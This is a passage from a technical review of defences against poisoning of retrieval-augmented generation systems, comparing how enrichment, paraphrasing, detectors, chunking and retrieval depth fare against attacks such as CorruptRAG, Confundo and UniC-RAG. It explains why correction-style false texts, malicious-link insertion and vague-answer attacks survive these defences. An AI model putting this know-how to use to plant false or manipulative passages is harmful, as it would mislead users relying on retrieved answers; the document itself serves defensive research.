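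Wen and colleagues call the defence simple and effective. It cut the success rate of the attack they studied by about two-thirds at k = 5 and by about half at k = 10. That attack relied on outnumbering the genuine passages, so adding more of them counters it directly, but CorruptRAG doesn't need to outnumber them.

### What the defender has to know

In these experiments, the defender writes passages only for the 100 questions that the attacker has chosen. A real attacker doesn't announce the target.

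A defender could try to cover every question that users might ask, but at five passages each, a million questions would need five million new passages, almost twice as many as the Natural Questions corpus contains. The defender would also have to check each passage and keep it up to date.

The defender must also know the correct answers. An organisation that has a verified answer to a question could return it directly, without having a generator choose between conflicting passages. If a language model supplies the answers, it may get some wrong, particularly for recent events, and each error would add five false passages to the corpus. Correct passages could also become outdated. If a company changed its chief executive, five passages naming the previous one would compete with the first true report of the new one.

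The defence makes most sense for a short list of important questions with stable answers, such as a company's refund policy or the maximum dose of a drug, because the operator can guess that an attacker might target them and can verify the answers. But a 72% attack success rate would be unacceptable for these questions.

### Rephrasing against a single text

Paraphrasing the question doesn't require knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO.

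The small drop on Natural Questions fits the retrieval results. Without a defence, the retriever returned the poisoned text for 98% of those questions. After rephrasing, the attack still succeeded on 91% of them. It normally can't succeed unless the generator reads the poisoned text, so the retriever must still have returned that text for at least about 91% of the questions. By the same reasoning, the minimum on MS-MARCO is 74%.

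The 18-point drop on MS-MARCO is larger than the 12 points that Zou and colleagues measured there with five black-box texts. The two experiments used different attacks, but the number of texts may partly explain the difference. An attack with one planted text fails if the rephrased question misses it, whereas a question that misses one of five still retrieves the others. A single CorruptRAG text may also be easier to miss on MS-MARCO. In the *ToxicRAG* retest, without rephrasing, at least one poisoned text reached the top five on 83% of MS-MARCO questions, compared with 99% or 100% on the other two sets.

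On MS-MARCO, rephrasing the question worked about as well against CorruptRAG-AS as adding five correct passages, which left the attack with a success rate of 72%. The two defences differed by two questions in 100. Rephrasing is far easier to deploy, because the operator can apply it to every question without guessing which ones are under attack. On Natural Questions, however, adding correct passages was clearly better, lowering the attack's success rate by 17 points, compared with 6 for rephrasing.

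### Warning the generator and detecting the text

Zhang and colleagues also prompted the generator, GPT-4-turbo, to ignore any instructions in the retrieved passages. This is a reasonable precaution against injected instructions but a poor match for CorruptRAG, because a generator can follow the prompt and still base its answer on a passage that describes the correct answer as outdated.

A more general warning, which could address false claims directly, may backfire. Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence and tested it against a single PoisonedRAG text, with Llama-3-8B as the generator. According to a language-model judge, the share of responses that endorsed the target answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Simple string matching also showed increases of 12 points on HotpotQA and 6 on Natural Questions, though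 the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Dahal and Xiong don't establish why the warning made things worse. When the judge gave a definite verdict, it agreed with human readers in 64 of 69 cases, but it gave no definite verdict on many other responses. The result also comes from one small model and one wording of the warning, but it is still a reason to test a cautionary prompt before relying on it.

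The warning also made some answers worse on questions that nobody had attacked. Among the Natural Questions responses that were correct without the warning, the judge found that 70 remained correct with it and 13 did not.

The fourth defence in the CorruptRAG paper uses a language model to detect poisoned texts. Zhang and colleagues measure its true positive rate, the share of poisoned texts that it flags, and its true negative rate, the share of clean texts that it does not flag. Both matter because poisoned texts are rare. For example, a detector might score 95% on each measure and check five passages per question. If an attacker had planted one text for one question in a thousand, the detector would flag about 250 clean passages for every poisoned one.

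A detector, like the generator, has to determine whether the supposed update in a correction-style document is true. If the detector relies on its parametric knowledge, it may flag genuine news that appeared after its training.

A detector that uses only retrieval scores avoids that problem, but its performance varies between datasets. The score-gap detector caught 59 of 60 successful single-text attacks on HotpotQA but only 32 of 64 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B as the generator, where the detector caught 78 of 80 on HotpotQA and 38 of 72 on Natural Questions. All of those attacks used PoisonedRAG texts. CorruptRAG-AK texts may be harder to catch this way, since they ranked first less often than PoisonedRAG texts in the *ToxicRAG* comparison and so may stand out less from the clean passages.

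## Enriching a whole corpus with correct passages: the RAG Security Bench tests

CorruptRAG still succeeded on roughly three questions in four when the defender added five correct passages per question. Adding correct passages worked far better in the RAG Security Bench, a benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues. On the larger of its two enriched Natural Questions corpora, one CorruptRAG variant never succeeded, and the other succeeded on one question in five. The most likely reason is that the added passages kept most of the poisoned texts out of the prompt. That was unlikely in the earlier test, because the system retrieved ten passages and the defender had added only five.

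### Two enriched versions of each corpus

Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets. They also built ten enriched corpora, a medium and a large expansion for each set, by adding passages that support the correct answers. Several of the researchers had also worked on CorruptRAG, one of the attacks tested.

These are the attack success rates (ASR) on Natural Questions:

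| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

On the original corpus, the two CorruptRAG variants were equally strong. On the medium expansion, CorruptRAG-AS and PoisonedRAG's plain false claims differed by only three questions in 100, which could easily be chance, while CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on half the questions. CorruptRAG-AK held up better on MS-MARCO, succeeding on 66% of questions with the medium expansion and 44% with the large one.

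The benchmark's introduction describes CorruptRAG-AS as resilient on the enriched corpora, but the results table shows CorruptRAG-AK as the resilient variant. The difference matters to a defender because a filter is also less likely to recognise AK than AS.

The 0% for CorruptRAG-AS comes from 100 attempts, so the attack's true success rate on a large corpus could still be as high as about 3%.

The retrieval scores imply that all these figures are for attacks with five planted texts per question, not one. Even so, the rates on the original corpus are lower than in the papers that introduced the attacks. Zou and colleagues reported 97% for PoisonedRAG with five texts, and Zhang and colleagues reported 97% for CorruptRAG-AS with one. Differences in generators, questions and scoring may all have contributed, so comparing the three corpora within the benchmark is safer than comparing its percentages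 with those in other papers.

### Displaced or outweighed

Correct passages can defeat a poisoned text in two ways. They can displace it by ranking above it and taking its place among the k retrieved passages, which breaks the retrieval condition. If the generator reads both, they can outweigh the poisoned text, so that the generator bases its answer on the correct passages. This breaks the generation condition.

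For a single planted text, the two effects multiply:

ASR ≈ R × g

Here R is recall, the share of questions for which the retriever returns the poisoned text, and g is the share of those questions for which the generator gives the target answer. Added correct passages lower R when they displace the poisoned text from the retrieved results, and they lower g when they outweigh it in what the generator reads. If there are several poisoned texts, g also depends on how many of them the generator reads.

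Retrieval F1 helps to show whether correct passages displace the poison or outweigh it, because it depends only on which passages the retriever returns. If adding correct passages lowers both ASR and F1, they have displaced at least some of the poison, but if ASR falls while F1 stays the same, they have outweighed poison that was still retrieved.

The conference poster by Wen and colleagues shows both patterns. At k = 10, adding five correct passages barely changed F1 (0.66 before and 0.65 after), so outweighing explains nearly all of the fall in ASR. At k = 5, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.42 and ASR from 98% to 31%, so displacement also contributed.

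The 67-point fall at k = 5 can be roughly split using the experiment in which Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages. With two poisoned passages among five and no added correct ones, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions. Wen and colleagues' defended system retrieved an average of 2.1 poisoned passages, and the attack succeeded on 31%. If the two systems were otherwise alike, retrieving about three fewer poisoned passages would explain 22 points of the fall. The other 45 would come from replacing them with passages that state the correct answer instead of passages that merely concern the topic.

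That estimate is approximate. The poster doesn't name its generator or retriever, or give the number of questions. Its precision and recall figures are consistent with the numbers of passages planted and retrieved in all six settings. The poster's statement that ASR "drops by half" fits the result at k = 10, but ASR drops by more than half at k = 5.

### Why CorruptRAG-AS fell so far

In the earlier test, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 80% of Natural Questions despite five correct passages. If the benchmark's system retrieved five passages, the generator could read at most four correct ones alongside a poisoned text, so they should have outweighed it no more often than in the earlier test. Yet the attack's success rate fell to 14%. The more plausible explanation is that correct passages displaced the poisoned texts from the retrieved results. If the attack still succeeded on about 80% of the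 questions where the generator read a poisoned text, the retriever must have returned one on only about 18% of questions (0.14 / 0.80).

The same calculation for CorruptRAG-AK gives about 62% of questions on the medium expansion and 25% on the large one. By this estimate, AK outlasted AS mainly because its texts kept their places in the ranking. Much of an AS text consists of phrases about outdated information, which have little to do with the question's topic and may move the text's embedding away from the question. For AK, a language model rewrites the text to be more like an ordinary passage on the topic.

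In the *ToxicRAG* experiments, by contrast, an AS text ranked first more often than an AK text when no passages were added. AK was also clearly better at influencing the small generators' answers in those tests, so some of its advantage in the benchmark may have come from the generation stage. It is also possible that AS texts rank well against ordinary passages but poorly against passages written to answer the question.

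Going from the medium to the large expansion lowered the success rate of CorruptRAG-AK from 50% to 20%, so adding more correct passages still helped. This does not show whether a correction-style document makes the generator discount correct passages, because the extra passages could have helped just by displacing more of the poisoned texts. Testing for discounting would require holding the number of retrieved poisoned texts fixed.

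### Why a larger k can help the attacker

On the medium expansion, retrieving more passages helped the correction-style attacks. Zou and colleagues found the opposite for PoisonedRAG, where raising k to 50 was the most effective defence they tested.

A simple model explains the reversal. Suppose that a corpus contains c correct passages and m poisoned texts for a question, that all of them rank above the ordinary passages, and that every order among them is equally likely. As long as k is no larger than c + m, the average number of poisoned texts retrieved is:

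k × m / (c + m)

Wen and colleagues tested five poisoned texts and five correct passages. The model predicts that 2.5 poisoned texts will be retrieved at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10, and they measured 2.1 and 4.9. The model is therefore reasonably accurate here, though the correct passages ranked slightly better than chance.

With one poisoned text, the formula becomes k / (c + 1), which is also the probability that the generator reads it:

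| Correct passages added (c) | Poisoned text retrieved at k = 5 | Poisoned text retrieved at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 91% |
| 20 | 24% | 48% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% |

Doubling k doubles the chance of retrieving the poisoned text, until retrieval is certain. The generator also reads more correct passages, which partly offsets this if the poison is a plain false claim. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the number of retrieved poisoned texts more than doubled between k = 5 and k = 10, but ASR rose only from 31% to 42%. The extra correct passages probably help less against a correction-style document, so a larger k would benefit the attacker more.

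How much k matters depends on how heavily the corpus has been enriched. On an ordinary corpus, the retriever already returns nearly every poisoned text at k = 5, so a larger k helps the attacker little. On a very heavily enriched corpus, the poisoned texts may rank too low for a slightly larger k to include them. With moderate enrichment, they often rank just below the cut-off, where a slightly larger k would include them. A defender who has enriched a corpus should therefore test a small k before following the usual advice to retrieve more.

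The model also suggests that enrichment protects better against one planted text than the benchmark's figures indicate. With 20 correct passages and k = 5, a single poisoned text reaches the generator on 24% of questions. If the attacker plants five, at least one does on 71%. These percentages assume that the attacker can't make a text outrank the correct passages, but an attacker who has the retriever's parameters may be able to.

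### How few correct passages an ordinary corpus supplies

Most questions have little natural protection of this kind. They usually had one supporting passage in the benchmark's count, fewer than three in the CorruptRAG paper's, and one or two according to Wen and colleagues. The other retrieved passages cannot outweigh a false claim, and they usually rank below a text written for that exact question.

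Some facts appear on many more web pages than others, and the attacker chooses which question to target. Thousands of pages may name the chief executive of a large company, which gives a web-based system something like the benchmark's large expansion without anyone having to add passages. A small supplier's safety certificate may appear on only one page. An attacker targeting the supplier would face much less competition from correct passages than the average results suggest, so a defender with a limited budget would gain most by adding passages on subjects that few pages cover.

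The form of the added passages matters too. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and list the RAG Security Bench among those whose poisoned texts contain the exact target question. The benchmark's added correct passages also contain the question, so they get the same advantage in the ranking as the poisoned texts. Ordinary passages lack this advantage. Without the question, Zou and colleagues' poisoned texts filled only half as many of the retrieved places on Natural Questions.

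A defender who added normal encyclopaedia paragraphs might therefore displace fewer poisoned passages than the benchmark did. Copying the question into each passage solves that problem only if the defender can predict how users will word the question. The attacker must also predict the wording, but for one question at a time.

Putting questions into clean passages would also interfere with some filters. Kumar and Sahaym examined the data released with RAGOrigin, a method for tracing a wrong answer to the texts that caused it. All 500 poisoned texts contained the target question, and none of the 9,500 clean texts did. A filter tuned on such data could end up removing any passage that contains the user's question. In a corpus enriched like the benchmark's, it would remove the defender's passages along with the attacker's.

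### A second, clean database

An operator could retrieve from a second database that the attacker can't reach, instead of writing new passages. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, as part of an experiment with 432 configurations. They combined two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), two generators, four ways of splitting documents and three database arrangements. The questions were 100 pairs with similar meanings from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

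In the first arrangement, the system had one database and the attacker had poisoned it. In the second, the system also had a clean copy of the same collection. In the third, the attacker had poisoned both copies. Each poisoned passage stated a false answer in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone and avoided mentioning the correct one, so none was a correction-style document.

Pereira and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results with the others held fixed. Adding a database moved the poisoned passage down the ranking by an average of 1.7 places, lowered ASR by only 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of correct answers by 6.0 points. Poisoning the second database as well moved the poisoned passage back up by 1.6 places, raised ASR by 6.2 points and lowered the share of correct answers by 6.6 points, so an operator with two poisoned databases was no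 better off than with one.

The benefit of the clean database is small compared with the falls of 38 to 75 points on the benchmark's medium Natural Questions corpus. The second database held copies of passages the system already had, most of which probably didn't answer the question. Duplicating a passage that doesn't mention the answer gives the generator no new reason to reject a false answer. Copies also can't displace a poisoned text that ranks first, because there is no clean passage above it to copy. If the system returns five passages, a text that moves from first place to third is still retrieved, though its position in the prompt might still affect the generator.

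A second database with different contents, such as a publisher's reference work alongside a web crawl, might protect better, but Pereira and colleagues didn't test one. Their results suggest that the databases have to be kept separate. If an operator regularly copies new documents from one to the other, a poisoned document will soon be in both.

Other choices mattered more than the second database. Using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout raised ASR by 16.9 points and reduced how often the model declined to answer by 8.0 points. Replacing BM25, a keyword-based retriever, with one that follows links between related documents lowered ASR by 14.3 points, while switching to an embedding-based retriever lowered it by 7.3 points. The poisoned passages repeated key terms from the question, which may have given them an unusual advantage under keyword search.

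In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance of retrieving a poisoned passage by 9.2 points, and often raised the attack success rate with the weaker retrievers. The retriever had sometimes missed the poisoned passage at k = 2. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' results, because their retriever already returned nearly all the poisoned texts at k = 5.

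### Rephrasing the question in the benchmark

Paraphrasing the question brought little or no improvement against most of the benchmark's targeted attacks. The exception was AgentPoison, whose success rate fell from 99% to 48%. Against Phantom, paraphrasing worsened the results.

AgentPoison relies on a trigger, a short string that the attacker has optimised and that must appear in the user's question. The trigger gives the question an unusual embedding, close to those of the planted texts. A paraphrase is likely to drop or change this odd string, and the question's embedding is then no longer close to theirs. Paraphrasing works here, as it did against jailbreaks in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, because the text it rewrites contains part of the attack.

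Phantom also responds to triggers, but these can be ordinary words, such as the name of a company or a person. A careful paraphrase would probably keep the name and may even make it more prominent. That could explain why paraphrasing failed, though not necessarily why the attack became more successful.

The CorruptRAG paper provides more direct evidence of how little rephrasing changes retrieval. With one planted text per question on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues measured recall as well as ASR:

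| Attack | Recall, original question | Recall, rephrased | ASR, original question | ASR, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 91% | 69% | 65% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Rephrasing didn't keep out the CorruptRAG texts at all, so any real effect on their success must have come at the generation stage, perhaps through the copied question, as Zou and colleagues suspected for PoisonedRAG. For PoisonedRAG, recall fell by eight points but ASR by only four.

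Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that the copied question influences the generator. Zhang and colleagues moved the question to a different position in the poisoned text without changing the claims. Recall stayed at 98% for both variants, but the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS fell from 97% to 78%, and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 95% to 87%.

Rephrasing the question might also weaken enrichment if the correct passages contain the original question, because they would no longer match the query exactly. The poisoned texts would lose the same match, so the ranking of correct and poisoned passages might not change much. An operator planning to use both defences would have to test them together.

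### The price of enrichment and who vouches for the text

Displacing a poisoned document takes many more passages than contradicting it. Under the simple model, keeping a single poisoned text out of the top five on 90% of questions takes 49 correct passages per question. Protecting 10,000 questions would take 490,000 passages, about 18% of the Natural Questions corpus. If the attacker then planted five texts for a question instead of one, the generator's chance of reading at least one would rise from 10% to about 40%. Bringing it back to 10% would take about 240 correct passages for that question, or nearly fifty for each poisoned text.

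Storage is cheap, and a language model can write the passages quickly, so checking that they are true takes the most effort. If the model works from documents already in the corpus instead of its parametric knowledge, a poisoned document could become the source for dozens of new passages that repeat its claim.

The CorruptRAG paper suggests that having a language model check the passages doesn't solve this. The detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on Natural Questions caught 95% of texts containing injected instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it caught only 10% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

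Outdated passages also do more harm in a heavily enriched corpus, because they can keep a true report out of the prompt. If the report ranks no better than 20 older passages that it contradicts, it reaches the prompt for only 24% of questions at k = 5. With five older passages, it would usually still reach the prompt, where the generator could use it.

Enrichment is therefore only as reliable as the process for deciding who may add text and whose text counts as correct. An operator could accept passages only from named editors or a trusted publisher, record the source and date of each one, and withdraw all of a source's passages if it proved unreliable. In their survey, Kumar and Sahaym found no defence that both keeps a trust score for each source and defines how to update it from feedback. Their own tests do not cover fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, which would include a mistaken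 passage added by the defender.

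## Rephrasing retrieved passages: the Confundo tests

In passage paraphrasing, a language model rewrites each retrieved passage before it reaches the generator. Unlike adding correct passages, this doesn't require the defender to know the answers in advance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Confundo* against one poisoned text per question. Paraphrasing the passages lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 88% to 76%, and rewriting the question as well lowered it to 73%.

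### What a rewrite removes and what it keeps

Rewriting can remove the parts of a passage that depend on exact wording. Some attackers use an optimisation program to choose a string of odd tokens, which they add to bring the passage closer to the question. A rewriting model will probably drop this string because it means nothing. It may also drop a copy of the user's question, whose presence seems to make generators rely on a passage more. The model may leave out any instruction to the generator or turn it into an ordinary statement.

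The rewrite has to keep the passage's claims, or the system could no longer answer ordinary questions. Suppose a town library is open until eight on Fridays, but someone plants the sentence "On Fridays the library closes at 6 p.m." A faithful rewrite might be "The library shuts at six in the evening on Fridays," which changes the wording but keeps the wrong closing time.

To change the time back to eight, a model would have to check the facts against a source other than the passage. A correction-style document would also survive paraphrasing, because a faithful rewrite would preserve its claim that an answer is out of date.

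### One poisoned text, three ways of rewriting

Confundo is a language model that Hu and colleagues trained to write poisoned texts that withstand rewording. They planted one text per question (m = 1), split the documents into chunks of 128 tokens, and retrieved three chunks (k = 3). They chose the chunk size and k to give the system its best accuracy. Most of the questions were about the Harry Potter books. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, the results were:

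| What the defender rewrites | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| The question | 81% |
| The retrieved passages | 76% |
| Both | 73% |

Rewriting the passages helped more than rewriting the question, which fits the retrieval results. Without a defence, the retriever returned Confundo's text for every question, so that text could become much less similar to the question and still be retrieved. With 100 questions, the number most of these studies use, a 7-point drop could be chance, but a 12-point drop probably isn't.

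The two rewrites seem to work almost independently. If each stopped the same share of attacks with or without the other, the ASR with both would be 0.88 × (0.81 / 0.88) × (0.76 / 0.88), or 70%. The measured ASR was close to that at 73%, so the attacker still got the target answer on nearly three questions in four.

With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the ASR without a defence was also 88%. Hu and colleagues give a single figure of 83% with rewriting, but don't specify which rewriting they mean. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 86% to 92% of questions with other generators, including a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They didn't report how well rewriting protects those models.

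A reranker, a second model that rescores and reorders the retrieved passages, lowered Confundo's attack success rate to 78%. That is within two percentage points of the rate with passage paraphrasing, and many RAG systems already use a reranker to improve their answers.

Hu and colleagues compared Confundo with four older attacks, including PoisonedRAG. The strongest of these, AuthChain, supports its false claim with a chain of evidence and appeals to authority. Without a defence, it succeeded on 54% of questions. Hu and colleagues give the older attacks' results under passage paraphrasing only in a bar chart, where all are lower than Confundo's.

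Paraphrasing the question is a useful defence against the older attacks, which lost much more effectiveness when the question changed. Hu and colleagues put the loss at 40% to 50% and write that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, but "halve" suggests a relative loss, which would leave AuthChain at about 27% to 32%.

### A second test, in which rewriting helped one attack

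In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of paraphrasing on 1,000 biomedical questions. They planted one document per question, retrieved five, and used GPT-4o mini both to rewrite and to answer. The attacker in their experiments had to guess how users would word their questions.

Their published success rates cover only the questions for which the retriever returned the poisoned document. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions where that happened gives the ASR over all 1,000:

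| Attack | No defence | Question rewritten | Passages rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 59.3% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 39.2% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| CorpusPoisoning | 24.8% | 20.1% | 30.1% |
| Prompt injection | 23.2% | 21.9% | 23.4% |

Passage paraphrasing lowered MIRAGE's ASR by 3 points, which could be chance even with 1,000 questions, and had no effect on PoisonedRAG. The prompt-injection result is more surprising, because rewriting should be best at removing instructions. The rewriting model may have kept the false answer that came with the instruction, or it may have followed the instruction, since it is also a language model reading an untrusted passage and is exposed to the same attack as the generator.

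Paraphrasing the retrieved passages raised CorpusPoisoning's success rate by about 5 points. This attack adds machine-chosen tokens that make a document hard to read. The generator cited the poisoned document on 98 questions before paraphrasing and 209 after. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o mini cleaned up the garbled text and left a fluent false claim, to which the generator gave more weight.

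A filter would have been a better defence than rephrasing against CorpusPoisoning. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out poisoned documents, it caught 86% of the CorpusPoisoning texts and flagged no clean ones, but it caught only 1% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 3% of MIRAGE's. An operator who wants both defences should filter first, because rephrasing could erase the oddities that a filter detects.

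It isn't clear why passage paraphrasing gained 12 points against Confundo and at most 3 against MIRAGE. The experiments used different generators, and Confundo's texts are only about 30 words long, so a rewrite may have changed a larger part of what made them persuasive. The defence also rewrites the clean passages. If that made the correct answer easier to find in the Harry Potter chunks, some of the 12 points would come from clearer clean passages rather than weaker poison. Rewriting only the poisoned passage, and then only the clean ones, would separate the two effects, but neither team tried this.

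### Why rewording the question sometimes halves an attack

The large losses that Hu and colleagues found seem to contradict earlier tests, in which paraphrasing the question lowered the success rates of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG by only a few points on most question sets. Much of the difference probably comes from how far the poisoned text ranks above the clean passages. Rephrasing the question may lower the poisoned text's score, but the text drops out of the top k results only if a clean passage overtakes it.

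In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which covers systems that retrieve program code, rephrasing lowered the average similarity between question and poisoned item from 0.77 to 0.72, but all 85 poisoned items stayed in the top three. The attack succeeded on 78 questions instead of 79.

The margin was probably much smaller for the older attacks in the Confundo tests. The system returned only three chunks, and each poisoned text could share its chunk with ordinary text, which would pull the chunk's embedding away from the question. The corpus also came from books about one set of characters and places, so many clean chunks would have been close to any given question. The original PoisonedRAG tests, by contrast, used five short poisoned texts per question and stored each one whole.

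The effect of paraphrasing also depends on what the attacker knows. PoisonedRAG lost heavily in the Confundo tests but only about one point in the MIRAGE tests. Chen and colleagues had withheld the users' questions from the attacker, so the poisoned texts were already written for other wordings, and a rephrased question was just one more wording the attacker hadn't seen. Paraphrasing likewise adds little in a deployed system whose users phrase their questions in many ways, because an attack that depends on one wording will already miss most of them.

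*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) also tested paraphrasing, in systems that take a question together with an image. Paraphrasing the text lowered the ASR of one attack from 94% to 74% on a set of visual questions. It hardly changed the ASR of another attack, which matched its planted image to the user's, because paraphrasing does not alter images.

### Splitting documents into chunks

Most RAG systems split long documents into chunks and index each chunk separately. A chunk boundary can fall in the middle of a poisoned text, leaving part of the claim in each chunk. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this problem because they used corpora of short passages. Hu and colleagues found in their tests that splitting documents weakened the older attacks considerably.

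*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) attributes the loss to the attacker tuning a whole document to resemble the question, while the retriever scores one chunk at a time. The paper's "signal retention rate" is the fraction of that resemblance that remains in the document's best chunk. A reranker can weaken the attack further because it tends to give low scores to chunks that read as incomplete.

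How often a split occurs depends on the length of the text. If a text of L tokens sits at a random point in a long document, and the chunks are C tokens long without overlap, a boundary cuts through the text with probability:

(L − 1) / C, for L no larger than C

Confundo's texts have at most 40 tokens, so splitting documents into 128-token chunks would cut about 30% of them. AuthChain's texts average 115 words, or roughly 150 tokens, so a text of average length would not fit in one 128-token chunk. With 512-token chunks, the chance of being cut falls to about 8% for a Confundo text and 29% for an AuthChain text.

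Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that a boundary doesn't cut a useful sentence in two. The overlap also keeps poisoned sentences whole. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any text of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk.

That may be why *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) found no protection from chunking. It tested an attack on whole topics, with dozens of poisoned documents, against chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128. With chunking, the ASR rose by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points. Many of the poisoned documents fitted into a single chunk, and the longer ones gave the retriever several pieces to find.

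Small chunks without overlap would therefore break up poisoned texts most effectively, but they would break up genuine explanations just as often. An attacker can also avoid this by publishing a short page. Chunking is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who can only insert a sentence into a long existing document.

### Attacks that don't aim for a wrong answer

Some attackers aim for something other than a false answer to a particular question. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planted 100 texts to make a system add a malicious link to its answers to 500 unrelated questions. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also promoted a website, but left the answer correct and assumed that the attacker doesn't know the questions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEJA, an attack that plants one document per question to make the generator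 give a fluent but noncommittal answer.

All three teams tested question paraphrasing. In this table, ASR is the share of questions on which the attacker got the intended link or vague answer:

| Attack | Question set | Retriever | ASR, original question | ASR, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniC-RAG | Natural Questions | Contriever | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| UniC-RAG | HotpotQA | Contriever | 90.8% | 91.0% |
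| UniC-RAG | MS-MARCO | Contriever | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| POISONCRAFT | Natural Questions | Contriever | 31.9% | 33.2% |
| POISONCRAFT | Natural Questions | SimCSE | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| DEJA | Natural Questions | Contriever | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| DEJA | HotpotQA | Contriever | 85.1% | 83.9% |

As with PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AS, rephrasing worked best on MS-MARCO. It cut the share of MS-MARCO questions that retrieved at least one UniC-RAG text from 84% to 69%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 20-point drop in ASR. On HotpotQA, every rephrased question still retrieved at least one.

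In the POISONCRAFT tests, the effect of rephrasing also depended on the retriever. Shao and colleagues ran the same set of more than 2,700 questions with two embedding models. With Contriever, the small rise after rephrasing could be chance, but with that many questions, the fall with SimCSE is too large to be. So an operator can't assume that a result measured with one retriever will hold for another.

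Against DEJA, question paraphrasing lowered the attacker's score by at most 5 points on these two sets and 3 on a set of financial questions. None of the three teams reports a test of passage paraphrasing. Passage paraphrasing might do more against UniC-RAG and POISONCRAFT, since both rely on instruction-like wording and optimised strings, but the prompt-injection result in the MIRAGE tests gives reason to doubt this. A document that casts doubt on every answer would probably still work after paraphrasing, because the doubt is part of its meaning.

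### Retrieving more passages against these attacks

Retrieving more passages (a larger k) was the best of the defences that Zou and colleagues tried against PoisonedRAG, but when Geng and colleagues raised k to between 30 and 50, the UniC-RAG attack generally succeeded more often. The exception was HotpotQA, where the attack success rate fell slightly but stayed above 95%.

Each PoisonedRAG text targets a single question, but all 100 UniC-RAG texts promote the same link, so a text written for one question also works on another. A larger k therefore gives the retriever more chances to return a UniC-RAG text that works.

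For other attacks, a larger k made the poison easier to retrieve but less effective once retrieved. In the MIRAGE tests, going from 5 to 20 passages raised the share of questions for which the poisoned document was retrieved from 76% to 95%, but lowered the rate at which a retrieved document produced the target answer from 78% to 63%. These two changes cancel out, although Chen and colleagues present the result as a decline. Over all questions, the ASR was 59.3% at k = 5, 58.5% at k = 10 and 59.7% at k = 20.

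The effect of raising k can depend on the generator. With GPT-4o mini, POISONCRAFT's ASR on Natural Questions stayed between 31% and 32% as k rose from 5 to 20. With DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, it rose from 38% to 56%. DeepSeek-R1 included the link nearly every time the retriever returned a poisoned text. Shao and colleagues found that its written reasoning treated the planted recommendation as helpful advice.

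Retrieving more passages didn't weaken DEJA either. As the number of retrieved passages (k) rose from 4 to 10, its success rate on Natural Questions went from 86% to 92% with Mistral-7B and changed by at most about 2 points with two Llama-2 models. The Mistral rise amounts to about six questions, so it could be chance. Still, extra passages may counteract a vague answer less than a false one, because if a document presents the evidence as conflicting, passages that differ in their details could seem to confirm it.

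### The cost of rewriting and the damage it could do

Paraphrasing the question takes one extra model call, while paraphrasing the k retrieved passages takes k calls, or one long call that rewrites them all together and risks mixing their contents. In the Confundo setup, the rewriting model would have to write almost 400 tokens per question, though the answer may need only a few. Separate calls can run in parallel, so the delay needn't grow with k, but the expense does. At k = 50, passage paraphrasing would probably be too expensive for most systems.

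An operator could save money by storing each rewrite and reusing it. Without stored rewrites, a system that retrieves five passages per question (k = 5) would rewrite as many passages as the whole Natural Questions corpus contains after about 536,000 questions. Rewriting the corpus before indexing it would also change the embeddings, and might remove a copied question early enough to affect retrieval. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

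The Confundo tests also didn't measure how much paraphrasing passages harms ordinary answers. A rewrite can drop a date, round a number or lose a word such as "not" or "until", and often no other retrieved passage would contain the missing information. The nearest evidence is the drop in answer quality that Jain and colleagues measured after paraphrasing ordinary instructions, but paraphrasing passages may have a different effect.

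Even a low error rate from rewriting could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions and an attacker has targeted 100 of them. A defence that lowers the ASR by 12 points would stop about 12 attacks. If rewriting spoiled one answer in a thousand, it would introduce about 100 new errors. The operator might accept those errors, because a successful attack may do far more harm than a random mistake, but would need to measure the error rate first.

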